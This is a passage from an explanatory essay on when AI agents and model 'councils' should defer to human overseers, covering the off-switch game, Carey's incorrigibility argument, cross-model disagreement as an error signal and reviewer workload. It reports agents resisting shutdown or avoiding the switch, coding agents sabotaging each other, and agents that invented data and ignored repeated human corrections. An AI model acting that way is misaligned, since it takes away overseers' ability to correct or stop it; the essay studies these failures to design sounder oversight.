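*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about what a human wants can give an agent a reason to let her decide, even when it could act on its own. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

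Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to a human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she judges perfectly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who judges perfectly is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

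Real people make mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability *h*, waiting is worth

0.6 × *h* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *h*) × 10 = 10*h* − 4.

This is more than 2 only if *h* is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours acting should wait only if the human is right more often than its own best guess. A robot that is 95 per cent sure should wait only for a human who is right more than 95 per cent of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

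They model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions as typically unrealistic and gives the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

The robot in this game is uncertain about what the human wants, which gives her an advantage that an engineer may lack. The demonstrator in Cohen and colleagues' work has the same advantage, because the system is predicting that person's own choices. The grid company can likewise settle a dispute between A and B about values, but its engineer might have no better information than they do about whether a sensor is broken.

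### An agent with the wrong goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument fails if programmers make a mistake in the agent's goal, and such mistakes are one of the main reasons for having an off switch. In Carey's example, a cautious action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent values the −50 outcome at +54.

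An agent with this error ignores an order to shut down because it is sure that continuing is better. The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2 from the game, no strategy gives a positive average result.

Carey then considers an agent whose software always obeys the shutdown order. The human can now order the cautious action and switch off any agent that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the place where the switch works, a faulty agent will do so. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when its goal is correct, so the agent accomplishes nothing. Giving it exactly what it expects to gain by continuing works only if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off, since it will avoid the switch for even a small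 benefit.

Carey therefore argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on as little as possible, such as one small piece of verified software, rather than on the agent's entire goal being correct. For a council, this means that separate software the members can't access should count the votes and hold the action, so that the members don't decide whether to consult a human. Many of Anthropic's coding agents asked a human to step in, but often only after they had sabotaged each other.

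### Whether disagreement predicts error

Recent evidence suggests that disagreement is a useful but incomplete warning of mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability the second model gave each word. This measure predicted mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty did on general-knowledge, trivia and mathematics questions. It also takes little compute, because the second model doesn't have to write an answer.

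Other evidence comes from literature reviews, where models decide which research papers are relevant. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends checking the papers on which models disagree, but warns that several models can share a misunderstanding. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found a similar problem. The models agreed closely with each other but were not very accurate, so combining their decisions could bring only limited gains.

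If the three checkers' errors are independent and a human reviews every split vote, the human sees 96 per cent of the cases in which the majority is wrong. If the checkers share a judgement half the time, the human sees only 21 per cent of those cases, because all three checkers are wrong together in the rest. Tests have found that real models make the same errors much more often than chance would predict, so a company can't assume that its reviewer will see close to 96 per cent.

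Members can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that human readers also disagreed about. Such texts may have no single right answer, and asking one more person may not settle the question. Rewriting the instructions might be more useful.

*When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a way to find these harder cases in public comments. Four models label each comment, then revise their labels after receiving each other's. People then concentrate on the comments on which the models still disagree. Some doubts may disappear during revision, so the first labels are worth keeping too.

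### Deciding when to ask

A company can decide when to ask a human by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a missed error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, using an estimate of the probability that a single model is right. If a review costs 5, a missed error costs 100 and the reviewer catches every error, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5 per cent.

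With the same figures and independent errors, a two-to-one verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a unanimous one about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the council should ask a human only when it is split. If the members share a judgement half the time, a unanimous verdict is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and the council should ask about those verdicts as well. Reviewing only split verdicts would miss most of the errors. At a minimum, the company should have people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, which would also help it estimate how often the members are wrong together.

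The Australian government's report of August 2026, by Reid and colleagues, suggests using the level of risk to decide when to ask a human. An automated policy can handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or low-confidence. A split vote could count as a sign of low confidence. The report presents these measures as options for organisations to weigh. For single agents, it refers readers to 2026 guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator and from Australia's cyber-security agency and its partners.

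Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent, take away its access to tools or undo its actions. A case they describe from the AI Village shows why. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file named after the list. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The search ended only when a human intervened. Anderson cites a related theoretical result that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does.

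### Too many questions and too little time

Suppose the council considers 1,000 actions a day and asks a human about every split. If the members' errors are independent, it would ask 270 questions a day. At five minutes each, answering them would take 22.5 hours, nearly a full day's work for three people. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, only about three of the 270 questions would concern a dangerous action, because these checkers split equally often over safe and dangerous ones. A split is therefore a sign of an unreliable vote rather than a dangerous action. An insider could also create more questions at any time by voting against the others.

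Reviewers who nearly always see safe actions may start approving everything. Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust automated results too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually lose the skills they need to judge those results. If the engineer confirms the majority's view every time, the company is paying for a review that produces the same decisions as a majority vote.

They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds that limit. A company can also slip known mistakes into the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch, and reserve some decisions for people to keep them in practice. Asking less often helps most. If only one action in twenty is irreversible and the council asks only about those, the 270 daily questions fall to about 14.

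A slow answer can also be worse than none. In the off-switch example, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces its value by less than 4. If each minute reduces it by 0.5, the robot should wait less than eight minutes for a perfect judge, or less than six for a human who is right 90 per cent of the time. Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents can spread faster than people can intervene, and recommend relying more on automatic limits.

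The grid company therefore has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers in time. If a relay will shut off the district in five minutes and the engineer usually takes ten to answer, waiting for the engineer will usually mean accepting the shutdown. The company could let the council take a small, reversible step in the meantime, such as asking large factories to use less power. If even that would come too late, the company could have the council follow the majority and tell the engineer afterwards.
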